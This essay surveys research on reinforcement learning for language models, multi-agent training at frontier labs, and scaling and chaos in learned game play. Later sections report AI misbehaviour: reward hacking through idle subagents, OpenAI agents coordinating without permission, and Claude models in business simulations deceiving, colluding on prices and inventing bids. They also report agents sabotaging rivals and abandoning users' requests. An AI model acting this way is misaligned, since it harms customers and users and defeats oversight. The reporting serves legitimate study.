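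### Longer training and harder tasks

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. A method called ProRL addresses this by training for longer on a wider variety of tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) credit ProRL with helping models solve more of the puzzles that the base model did badly on, but note that the broad mixture of training data makes it hard to identify why.

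Sun and colleagues' own experiment is the strongest evidence for new ability. They adapted a puzzle game, Manufactoria, in which the player builds machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write the machines in a programming language the researchers had invented, so it could not have seen solutions in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, because every attempt earned zero. The researchers therefore began with partial credit for each test case passed, then switched to all-or-nothing rewards. Success stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then climbed to nearly 100%.

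The result shows that reinforcement learning can take a model from no observed successes to mastery. Because the designers supplied the partial credit, it does not show that self-play would have reached mastery without that help.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They pretrained small models from scratch on synthetic problems needing 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20. On this account, Yue and colleagues saw no new ability because pretraining had already covered their benchmarks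 well. The result is encouraging for self-play, since a good opponent or proposer keeps tasks at the edge of what the learner can do.

In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also controlled the pretraining data. Their model first learned simple steps for rewriting strings of symbols. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then taught it to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

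The two explanations are harder to tell apart when a problem takes many steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time. It succeeds in 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, of attempts, and has only an 18% chance of a single success in 256. If training raises each step to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model has only become more reliable at things it could already do, yet it now solves a problem it almost never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains much of the apparent emergence of new abilities this way.

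### The dispute in 2026

A fall in pass@256 is weaker evidence against new ability than it first seemed. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable, so pass@256 fell. A problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of producing no success in 256, so the model may still be able to solve some of the problems counted as unsolvable, but only rarely. Much of the loss came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

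Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on problems where all or nearly all of the model's eight attempts had failed. GRPO, a widely used policy gradient method, normally gives no training signal when every attempt fails, but their version penalises every wrong attempt, which pushes the model towards answers it has not tried. Pass@256 on the AIME 2025 competition rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but this was a gain of only three problems, from 16 to 19. On three larger benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within half a percentage point of the base model's.

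*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger gain with outside help. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. Three rounds of training that each added a teacher's worked solutions to a few problems near the limit of each model's ability raised it by 9.8 points. The new methods may well have come from the teacher. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reported that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and its trained version solved 19. The team cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, although it had not tested a recipe like ProRL's.

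Ordinary reinforcement learning on familiar maths therefore seems mostly to draw out existing ability. Reinforcement learning can add ability when tasks are just beyond the model's reach and the model can learn from failed attempts, for example through partial credit. Most of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, trained for far less time than frontier models.

### Random rewards

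Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested in *Spurious Rewards* how little information a reward needs to contain. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark, with five reward rules.

| An attempt earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
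| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts an answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so they cannot teach a model maths. Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to something the model already did. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it, and it was right in 61% of those answers compared with 28% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

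The researchers argue that random rewards favour an existing habit because of clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Random increases and decreases would otherwise cancel out, but the limit makes them favour what the model already tends to write. When the researchers removed clipping, the consistent gain disappeared.

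Others dispute this. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model, which produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. The model may instead have memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, while Llama3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than correctness changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. But memorisation cannot explain all the gains, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) found that random rewards also improved results on newly generated problems.

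Random and incorrect rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. Self-play research relies heavily on Qwen, so this difference makes its results harder to interpret. If random rewards can raise a Qwen model's maths score by 21 points, a 10-point gain after training on poker does not show that the model learned anything from poker. R-Zero is especially open to this objection because it rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, much like the second rule in the table. However, the evidence applies less directly to SPIRAL and R-Zero than to Absolute Zero, because the main SPIRAL and R-Zero results use Qwen3, while Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5.

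### Controls for self-play

Five controls would go a long way towards answering the objection.

| Control | What it would rule out | Use in self-play studies |
|---|---|---|
| Several model families | A quirk of one family's pretraining | SPIRAL, Absolute Zero and GameSmith |
| Random-reward baseline | Gains that almost any training would produce | Missing from the headline comparisons |
| Fixed opponents | Gains from playing games at all | SPIRAL and MARSHAL |
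| Tests newer than the model | Memorised answers | Headline averages include older public benchmarks |
| Large k | More reliable use of existing ability | Headline scores measure accuracy, not pass@k |

In all three studies that compared model families, a Qwen model gained the most from self-play. That fits the idea that self-play draws out something particular to Qwen, although Qwen models may also just be better learners.

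The fixed-opponent tests are the best existing answer to Shao and colleagues. Qwen3-4B-Base did not improve on the benchmarks when it played poker against an opponent that never changed, so practice at writing out reasoning and legal moves was not enough by itself. A more direct control would be to run the same games but choose each winner by coin toss. This would need many repetitions, because random rewards can produce very different results from run to run. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, 16 random-reward runs began at 13.5% accuracy and gained 4.5 points on average, but one finished at 80%.

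### Agents that started from nothing

There is little doubt that self-play added ability to AlphaGo Zero and the hide-and-seek agents, which began with random weights and so cannot have taken their skills from human text. But even for these agents, pass@k is a sensible test only if k is limited. A random Go player gives every legal move some chance, so with enough attempts it would play a perfect game. If it has about 200 choices on each of 100 turns, the chance of any particular sequence of its moves is about 1 in 10²³⁰. Nobody would say that the random network already knew how to play. Yue and colleagues make the same point about random text, and argue that a base model should be judged by whether it succeeds within a practical number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. The difference between drawing out an ability and adding one is thus partly a matter of degree, and a pretrained language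 model starts out far less random than the Go player.

### What a test could find beforehand

The answer matters for forecasting because testers could in principle find a latent ability before training brings it out. Sometimes this is easy. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its MATH-500 score by 15 points with no further training. Repeated sampling can find rarer abilities, but if a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success. They also need to know which task to set and how to recognise success, which is harder when nobody has imagined the strategy, as with box surfing.

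A model's score before reinforcement learning can be a poor guide to how much it will improve. Mao and colleagues took two versions of an OLMo model from different points in its pretraining, both with 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. They propose a short period of training with random rewards as a test, since any consistent improvement must come from the model and the prompt. This would reveal some abilities that are easy to draw out, but a model that fails the test may still learn a great deal from correct rewards.

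When training adds an ability, testing for the full skill beforehand gives the wrong prediction. Testers who tried Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the Manufactoria puzzles would have recorded no successes in 128 attempts, and might reasonably have concluded that the puzzles were beyond it. They might have done better by measuring partial success, such as how many test cases its programs passed, but someone would first have had to think of testing it on those puzzles.

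## Multi-agent training in frontier models

Outsiders know about frontier model training mainly from what developers choose to publish. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has explained in some detail how it trains one model to direct many others. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed much less, but each has blamed unwanted behaviour on training that involved other agents.

A product that runs many agents at once is not evidence that its developer trained them together. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* describes a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that runs hundreds of subagents on a single task. A capable model could do this by following written instructions, without ever having worked with another agent during training.

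### How Moonshot trains an orchestrator

Moonshot calls its method parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL) in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report on a model with about a trillion parameters. An orchestrator, the model that divides up a task, learns when to hand parts of it to subagents and what to ask of them. Training works roughly as follows:

1. The orchestrator gets a task and tools for creating subagents. Nothing in the task tells it to use them.
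2. At each stage, it either does something itself, such as searching the web, or creates a group of subagents and gives each one a subtask.
3. The subagents work at the same time and report back. The orchestrator treats their reports as observations, just like search results.
4. The training program scores several attempts at the same task and compares each score with the average.
5. The program updates the orchestrator's policy. The subagents are frozen models saved at earlier points in training, and they do not change.

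Moonshot chose tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within the step limit. Some involve looking up many independent facts, and others following several lines of reasoning before combining them.

Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. One is credit assignment, since a group can get the right answer even if one subagent made mistakes, or fail even if most did well. The other is that training all the agents together tends to be unstable.

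### What each reward is for

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

Here r_perf measures the quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and r_finish rewards it for the share of subtasks they complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two bonuses.

A made-up example shows why Moonshot needs the bonuses. Suppose that early in training the orchestrator solves 50% of tasks when it works alone but only 40% when it divides them, because it does not yet divide them well. Let both weights be 0.2, let r_parallel be 1 whenever the orchestrator creates several subagents, and let subagents finish 90% of real subtasks.

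| Strategy | Average reward from r_perf alone | With r_parallel added | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Work alone but create idle subagents | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Divide the task | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

If the orchestrator were rewarded only for the final result, it would stop delegating before it had learned to delegate well. Moonshot calls this "serial collapse". It is a local optimum, like the one reached by walkers in the POET experiments that stopped in front of obstacles.

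Adding r_parallel makes delegation worthwhile, but the highest reward then goes to an orchestrator that creates subagents it doesn't need and does the work itself. Moonshot calls this "spurious parallelism" and classes it as reward hacking. Once r_finish is added, dividing the task earns the most reward of the three strategies.

The loophole is still not fully closed. An orchestrator that worked alone and gave its subagents trivial subtasks, which they always finished, would earn 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.90. Moonshot gradually reduces both weights to zero during training, so eventually only the result counts. If the orchestrator hasn't become better at dividing tasks than at doing them alone by then, training will again favor working alone.

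Moonshot also limits each attempt by its "critical steps", which measure how long the work takes when subagents run in parallel. For each stage, the program adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

Suppose the orchestrator spends one step creating three subagents, which take 6, 10 and 26 steps, and one more step writing the answer. The agents take 44 steps in total, but only 1 + 26 + 1 = 28 are critical. If the orchestrator divides the same work evenly, so that each subagent takes 14 steps, the critical steps fall to 16. An extra subagent with a pointless subtask does not reduce this number.

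### What the swarm gained

Moonshot reports that its "Agent Swarm" completed wide searches up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. This saves elapsed time but not computation, because the subagents together may take at least as many steps as one agent would. On WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents collect many separate facts, the score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%.

On BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find hard-to-locate information online, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% as a swarm. But a single K2.5 agent that discarded its old context scored 74.9%, about four-fifths of the improvement without any subagents. Prompt Engineering Guide notes that each subagent keeps its own working memory and returns only what is relevant, which stops the orchestrator's context from filling up. Much of the gain may therefore come from better use of memory. Measuring what PARL itself contributed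 would require testing the same model with the same tools before it was trained as an orchestrator.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists limits of 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for Kimi K2.5, and 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. It treats the higher limits as a product fact, not as evidence of a new training result. In one of Kimi's demonstrations, K2.5 created 100 subagents to find the leading creators in 100 niche YouTube subjects.

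Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* sums up the design as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach". The current version, K3 Swarm, has the same limits as K2.6, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm* still credits PARL. This suggests that K3's subagents are frozen too, but the method's name does not prove it. The survey labels K2.5's training "frozen-then-joint", which would mean that the subagents eventually learned as well, but Moonshot's own description has no joint stage.

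### Why this is not yet an autocurriculum

In an autocurriculum, each learner's progress gives the others something new to learn. PARL has only one learner, the orchestrator, because its subagents are frozen. If the subagents start to miss items when they receive lists of more than ten, the orchestrator will learn to hand out lists of ten and then have nothing more to learn about list length. If the subagents were learning too, they might get better at long lists. Lists of twenty would then be the better choice, and practice on those would improve the subagents again.

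Moonshot changes the subagents during training, starting with small models and later switching to larger ones. The orchestrator presumably has to adjust, since larger models can handle harder subtasks. But Moonshot decides when to switch, so the curriculum is hand-made. If the company regularly replaced the frozen subagents with the newly trained model, training would be closer to self-play against past versions.

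Freezing the subagents probably makes the system easier to supervise. Agents that learn together can develop private conventions, as the Hanabi players did, but PARL's orchestrator has to write instructions that a frozen model already understands, so those instructions are likely to stay close to ordinary language. They could still become strange, because a learner can discover quirks in a fixed partner, as the Go adversary did when it found a weakness in frozen copies of KataGo.

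Researchers already have tools for training several language models together. *AgentJet* (2026) presents a research framework for this and uses it to train models on Werewolf, a game in which a hidden team tries to eliminate the other players. The players shared one set of weights in some experiments and had separate weights in others. Both arrangements let players adapt to each other, as in hide-and-seek, but these experiments do not show that any frontier developer uses either arrangement at scale.

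### Delegation in OpenAI's training

OpenAI intends its agents to work in isolation in most training and evaluation settings. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that "some fraction of samples" allow a model to delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate with one another.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate coordinated with one another without permission, and OpenAI believes that multi-agent training contributed.

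The explanation is plausible, because a model that earns reward for sharing work on some tasks may learn to look for collaborators on others. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication became more common over a training run, which suggests that training reinforced it. But communication can help an agent earn reward whether or not it has practised delegation. OpenAI would have to compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the multi-agent samples to separate these explanations, and its account includes no such comparison.

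If OpenAI is right, a skill it deliberately trained appeared in settings where OpenAI had not allowed it. The hide-and-seek agents, by contrast, could hardly use their building skills outside the game. Pretraining already gives a language model general concepts of teamwork, so what it learns from a few collaborative tasks may carry over much more widely. The skill itself would then be easier to predict than the settings where it will appear.

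OpenAI is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. Anthropic's earlier training for a related purpose had an unwanted side effect.

### Business training and dishonesty at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 discusses the model's results on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation run by the testing company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance.

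The previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to "misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and left it out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then found no clear instances in Opus 4.8 of the worrying behavior seen in other recent models. Opus 4.8 also made less money, which Anthropic attributes to it falling for scams more often and negotiating worse deals.

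| Model | Final balance at high reasoning effort | Final balance at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Removing the training probably does not explain the whole drop. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at high effort. Andon Labs suggests in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that this forced the model to compress its history more often, so it forgot more. The 27% drop at high effort is therefore a better estimate of the training's effect than the 73% drop at maximum effort, though the two models also differ in other ways.

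Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 had colluded on prices and deceived other players before Opus 4.7 behaved similarly.

This behavior also returned in later models. Vending-Bench Arena is Andon Labs' competitive version of the simulation, in which models run vending machines at the same location. The notes in *Andon Labs* describe a version whose instructions threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 competed in the Arena against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one of the three to initiate price collusion. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In one case, it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies in order to control the competitor's prices. Claude Opus 5 later set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids and breaking truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus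 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

Anthropic's account is good evidence that the training made Opus 4.7 more dishonest, because the company investigated the cause and behaviour improved in the next model. It is much weaker evidence that collusion requires such training. Fable 5 and Opus 5 may have had similar training, since Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it was working on new ways to teach business skills. Alternatively, a capable model told to maximise profit may work out that price-fixing is profitable.

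Besides reducing profits, removing the training may have made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more vulnerable to it than Opus 4.7, and *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary, suggests that the missing training was the likely reason. Learning to resist manipulation and learning to manipulate may be hard to separate, since both require a model to think about how one party can mislead another.

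The table separates what the three companies have disclosed from what remains inference or is unknown.

| Company | Disclosed | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Only the orchestrator learned in K2.5 and K2.6 | K3 uses frozen subagents too | Whether newly trained orchestrators become the next subagents |
| OpenAI | Some samples allow delegation and communication | This training led to unauthorised collaboration | The size of the fraction, the rewards, and whether the agents receiving work also learn |
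| Anthropic | Opus 4.7's business and adversarial training contributed to dishonesty | Similar training explains collusion in other models | The rewards, and whether the adversarial agents were learning or fixed |

### How rewards change the incentives

The missing information about rewards matters because the same agents can learn to help or harm one another depending on how the developer divides the reward. The comparison below is based on reasoning about incentives, not on results from frontier training.

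Suppose agents A and B each produce 5 units of useful work. A can give up one unit of its own work to help B, which raises B's output by 3, or to hinder B, which lowers it by 3.

| What A does | A's output | B's output | Cooperative reward (total output) | Individual reward (A's output) | Competitive reward (A's output minus B's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Helps B | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | −4 |
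| Hinders B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

A does best by helping under the cooperative reward, by ignoring B under the individual reward, and by hindering B under the competitive one.

**Fully cooperative training** gives agents no reason to deceive their teammates. But if the program that scores their work has a flaw, they all gain from exploiting it and none gains from reporting it. The habit of helping may also extend to agents outside the team, which is roughly what OpenAI thinks happened. PARL's orchestrator has a cooperative reward because it is rewarded for the group's result, but its subagents don't learn from that reward.

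**Individual rewards** make it easier to see who did what, but they encourage agents to keep useful discoveries to themselves or take credit for others' work. A better measure of contribution can fix part of this problem. If A's reward is the total output minus what B would have produced without A, then A earns 12 − 5 = 7 for helping, 5 for ignoring B and 1 for hindering. But finding out what B would have produced may require rerunning the whole task without A.

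Competitive training puts the most pressure on agents to find each other's mistakes, and it is the kind of training most likely to produce an arms race like the one in hide-and-seek. It also rewards bluffing and sabotage unless the rules prevent them.

Collusion also requires a game in which both sides can gain from an agreement, which is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game. Two competing vending machine owners can both gain at their customers' expense. Suppose each buys cans for $1 and sells 50 of them at $2, for a profit of $50. If both raise the price to $3 and each sells only 40, each makes $80. Scoring each owner by how much more profit it makes than the other would remove the incentive to fix prices, since the difference is zero either way, but it would give each owner a reason to sabotage the other.

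## What can be predicted about multi-agent training

A developer can work out from the rewards that price-fixing would be profitable, as it would be for two vending machine owners. But the rewards alone don't show whether the agents will discover this strategy, how good at business they will become, or what will happen when eight of them share a market. These are separate questions, and researchers have had much more success predicting agents' strength than their strategies or group behaviour.

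### Strength

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that relates performance to a resource such as computation or network size. Jones looked for one in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect their own two opposite sides of the board (*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, 2021). Hex has the same rules on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the game's difficulty as well as the network's size. The experiment used about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9.

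Once agents began to improve on random play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, until they approached perfect play. An agent with twice its opponent's training computation won roughly two-thirds of their games. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, so going from 5 × 5 to 9 × 9 took about 7⁴, or 2,400, times as much. Equations fitted only to small boards predicted the results on larger ones well. Jones saw no jumps in strength, though he had wondered whether they would occur when agents discovered some key insight.

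Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, a game about making lines of five on a board with rotating quarters. If two agents have amounts X₁ and X₂ of some resource, the first agent's expected score is

E₁ = 1 / (1 + (X₂/X₁)^α)

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½, and α measures how much the resource matters. The table shows what doubling a resource is worth.

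| Resource | Game | α | Expected score with twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network parameters | Connect Four | 0.88 | 65% |
| Network parameters | Pentago | 0.87 | 65% |
| Training computation | Connect Four | 0.55 | 59% |
| Training computation | Pentago | 0.55 | 59% |
| Training computation | Hex (from Jones's data) | about 1.3 | 71% |

The figures for parameters assume ample computation, and those for computation in Connect Four and Pentago assume the best network size for the computation available. Together they imply that a developer with ten times the computation should use a network about four times as large. Nobody knows why extra computation improved play so much more in Hex, though Neumann and Gros suggest that the game or the shape of the networks could be responsible. A developer therefore cannot safely use α from another game and has to measure it in smaller runs.

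Predictions of scaling also depend on how performance is measured. Neumann and Gros found that a network's error on positions labelled by a game-solving program poorly predicted how its playing strength would scale. Ratings were a better guide, but they depend on the opponents. As a check, the researchers rated the Connect Four agents against players of varying strength built from a perfect solver, and got almost the same scaling exponent.

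Strength does not always rise smoothly, however. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros trained agents on Checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Larger networks played better up to a certain size, then abruptly worse. They had not reached perfect play, because Oware agents trained with different settings achieved higher ratings. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have predicted further improvement where strength in fact fell.

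Neumann and Gros suspect the cause is a fairly small set of final positions that keeps coming up in training, because players remove pieces until the board is nearly empty. In Oware, the larger networks judged these late positions better than the smaller ones did, but judged openings worse. The largest network at first improved on openings and later got worse at them. Better judgment of late positions doesn't make up for worse judgment of openings, since search can usually solve a nearly finished game by brute force. The explanation is still tentative, because simply removing the late positions from training does not solve the problem.

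### Scaling curves for language models

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, fitted a curve to self-play by a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. One copy of the model wrote practice problems related to 3,323 target theorems, and another tried to solve both the practice problems and the targets. The curve gives the share of targets solved, R, after C attempts:

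R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the number of attempts needed to reach half the total gain, and B sets how quickly the curve approaches the ceiling.

When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, the proposer increasingly wrote long, convoluted statements with clauses joined by "or". Over 80% of its problems eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The proposer was producing more usable practice problems than before, so a count of them would have looked encouraging, but the solver made less progress on the targets. Bailey and colleagues prevented this by adding a frozen copy of the model, the Guide, to score each problem for relevance and clarity.

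The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This gap is not much larger than the 1.1% by which the ceiling varied when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data. Both curves are smooth, but nobody could have predicted from either what kind of problem the proposer would write.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes training that starts from random weights. A generator network writes short programs, and a learner network is trained to predict the bytes they output. The researchers considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but random bytes would earn that reward. They instead rewarded programs that would push the learner further in the direction its recent training had taken it.

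The learner's error on real text, images and speech fell as a power law in computation, although it had never trained on any of them. Its error on some text and DNA was, however, used to choose training settings. Sampling programs at random gave much slower progress. The generator had found a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, while random sampling would be expected to need more than 53,000 rounds. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so these results are far from being evidence about frontier training.

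### Strategies and chaos

Even in rock-paper-scissors, two learners can be impossible to predict for long. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied players who gradually shift towards moves that have worked. For the first player, the probability xᵢ of move i changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

where (Ay)ᵢ is the average payoff of move i against the opponent's current mixture of moves, and x·Ay is the player's average payoff over all its moves. If a player chooses paper 20% of the time and paper earns 0.3 more than the player's average, the probability of paper rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

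When ties are worth nothing, the probabilities follow regular loops. Sato and colleagues then made ties slightly favour one player at the other's expense, which keeps the game zero-sum. From some starting points the learning became chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting probabilities grew exponentially. In one case, with a tie bonus of 0.25, they grew by about 5% per unit of time. At that rate, a forecast based on starting probabilities known to one part in a million would fail after about 280 units. Knowing them a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 140 units.

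Each player's long-run average payoff still equalled the equilibrium payoff, so a game can have a predictable average result even when nobody can predict the moves. This property depends on the set-up. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) describes learners with fixed step sizes whose chaotic behaviour leaves them worse off than at equilibrium, even on average. The original result also assumes perfect memory. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* reports that learners with fading memory can show regular cycles as well as chaos.

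In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) generated two-player games with 50 moves per player and random payoffs to see how common chaos might be. Learning usually settled down when the games were close to zero-sum and the players forgot old results quickly. With longer memories and less directly opposed payoffs, it often went into cycles or chaos. In the most complex example, a move's probability could fall as low as 10⁻⁷², low enough for an observer to conclude that the players had abandoned it for good, and later rise again in a burst.

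Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to more than two players. When the players' payoffs are unrelated and there are very many possible moves, learning settles down only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where p is the number of players, α is how fast they forget, and β is how strongly they favour successful moves, adjusted for the size of the game. (This α is not the exponent in the scaling laws.) The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. If their interests conflict, players below the threshold usually behave chaotically. If their interests are aligned, they settle on one of several outcomes depending on where they started. The simulations that Sanders and colleagues ran to check the theory had at most five players, with only four moves each.

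None of the results in these papers come from training a neural network. The payoffs in their games are random and fixed, whereas real games have structure that a network can exploit. In their main models, players also learn from what every possible move would have earned, while a reinforcement learning agent sees only the result of the move it made. In a network, changing the response to one situation changes the response to many others. Developers can also train agents against a mixture of past opponents, which suppresses some cycles. But training many language-model agents with long memories and mixed motives has several of the features that made learning unstable in the papers' models.

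Experiments with neural networks give mixed evidence on whether repeated training produces the same strategies. AlphaZero's preferred reply in the Ruy Lopez varied between training runs with different random seeds, while hide-and-seek agents in a separate replication developed the same sequence of strategies as the originals, up to ramp defence. The theory of chaotic learning is a good reason to distrust detailed long-range forecasts, but it does not establish that large networks learn chaotically.

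Chaos is also a different problem from the one the hide-and-seek designers had, which was that agents used a move, box surfing, that nobody had listed in advance. In the chaotic models, every move is specified from the start, and the difficulty is knowing when players will use it.

### Groups of finished models

Knowing how one agent behaves is often not enough to predict how a group will behave. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which already trained Claude models interacted with each other. Because the models were not learning together, the results are evidence of how agents behave before joint training, but not of how joint training would change them.

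In one experiment, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too. But fierce competition could also produce identical prices, so the price level matters, and Anthropic does not report it for this version.

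Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Tests of single agents can badly understate the risk that many agents fail at once. Suppose each of ten agents makes some dangerous mistake 5% of the time. All ten will make it together about once in ten trillion trials if they err independently, but once in 20 if they always choose alike. Real copies fall between these extremes, and Anthropic expects agents with different instructions and histories to vary more than those in its experiments.

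In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible goals. Each had to convert the same Python program to a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. They disabled rivals' accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rivals' programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

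| Model | How the conflicts ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens of runs unresolved |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of runs |

Agents that reached a truce had not always behaved well. The Mythos models often locked their rivals out before letting them back in. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. In one, the agent working in Rust planned to propose measures that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' requests. This ended the conflict but may not be what those users would have wanted.

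Agents that perform well alone can also perform poorly as a group. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents so that the evidence all four had favoured the wrong option. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, while groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%.

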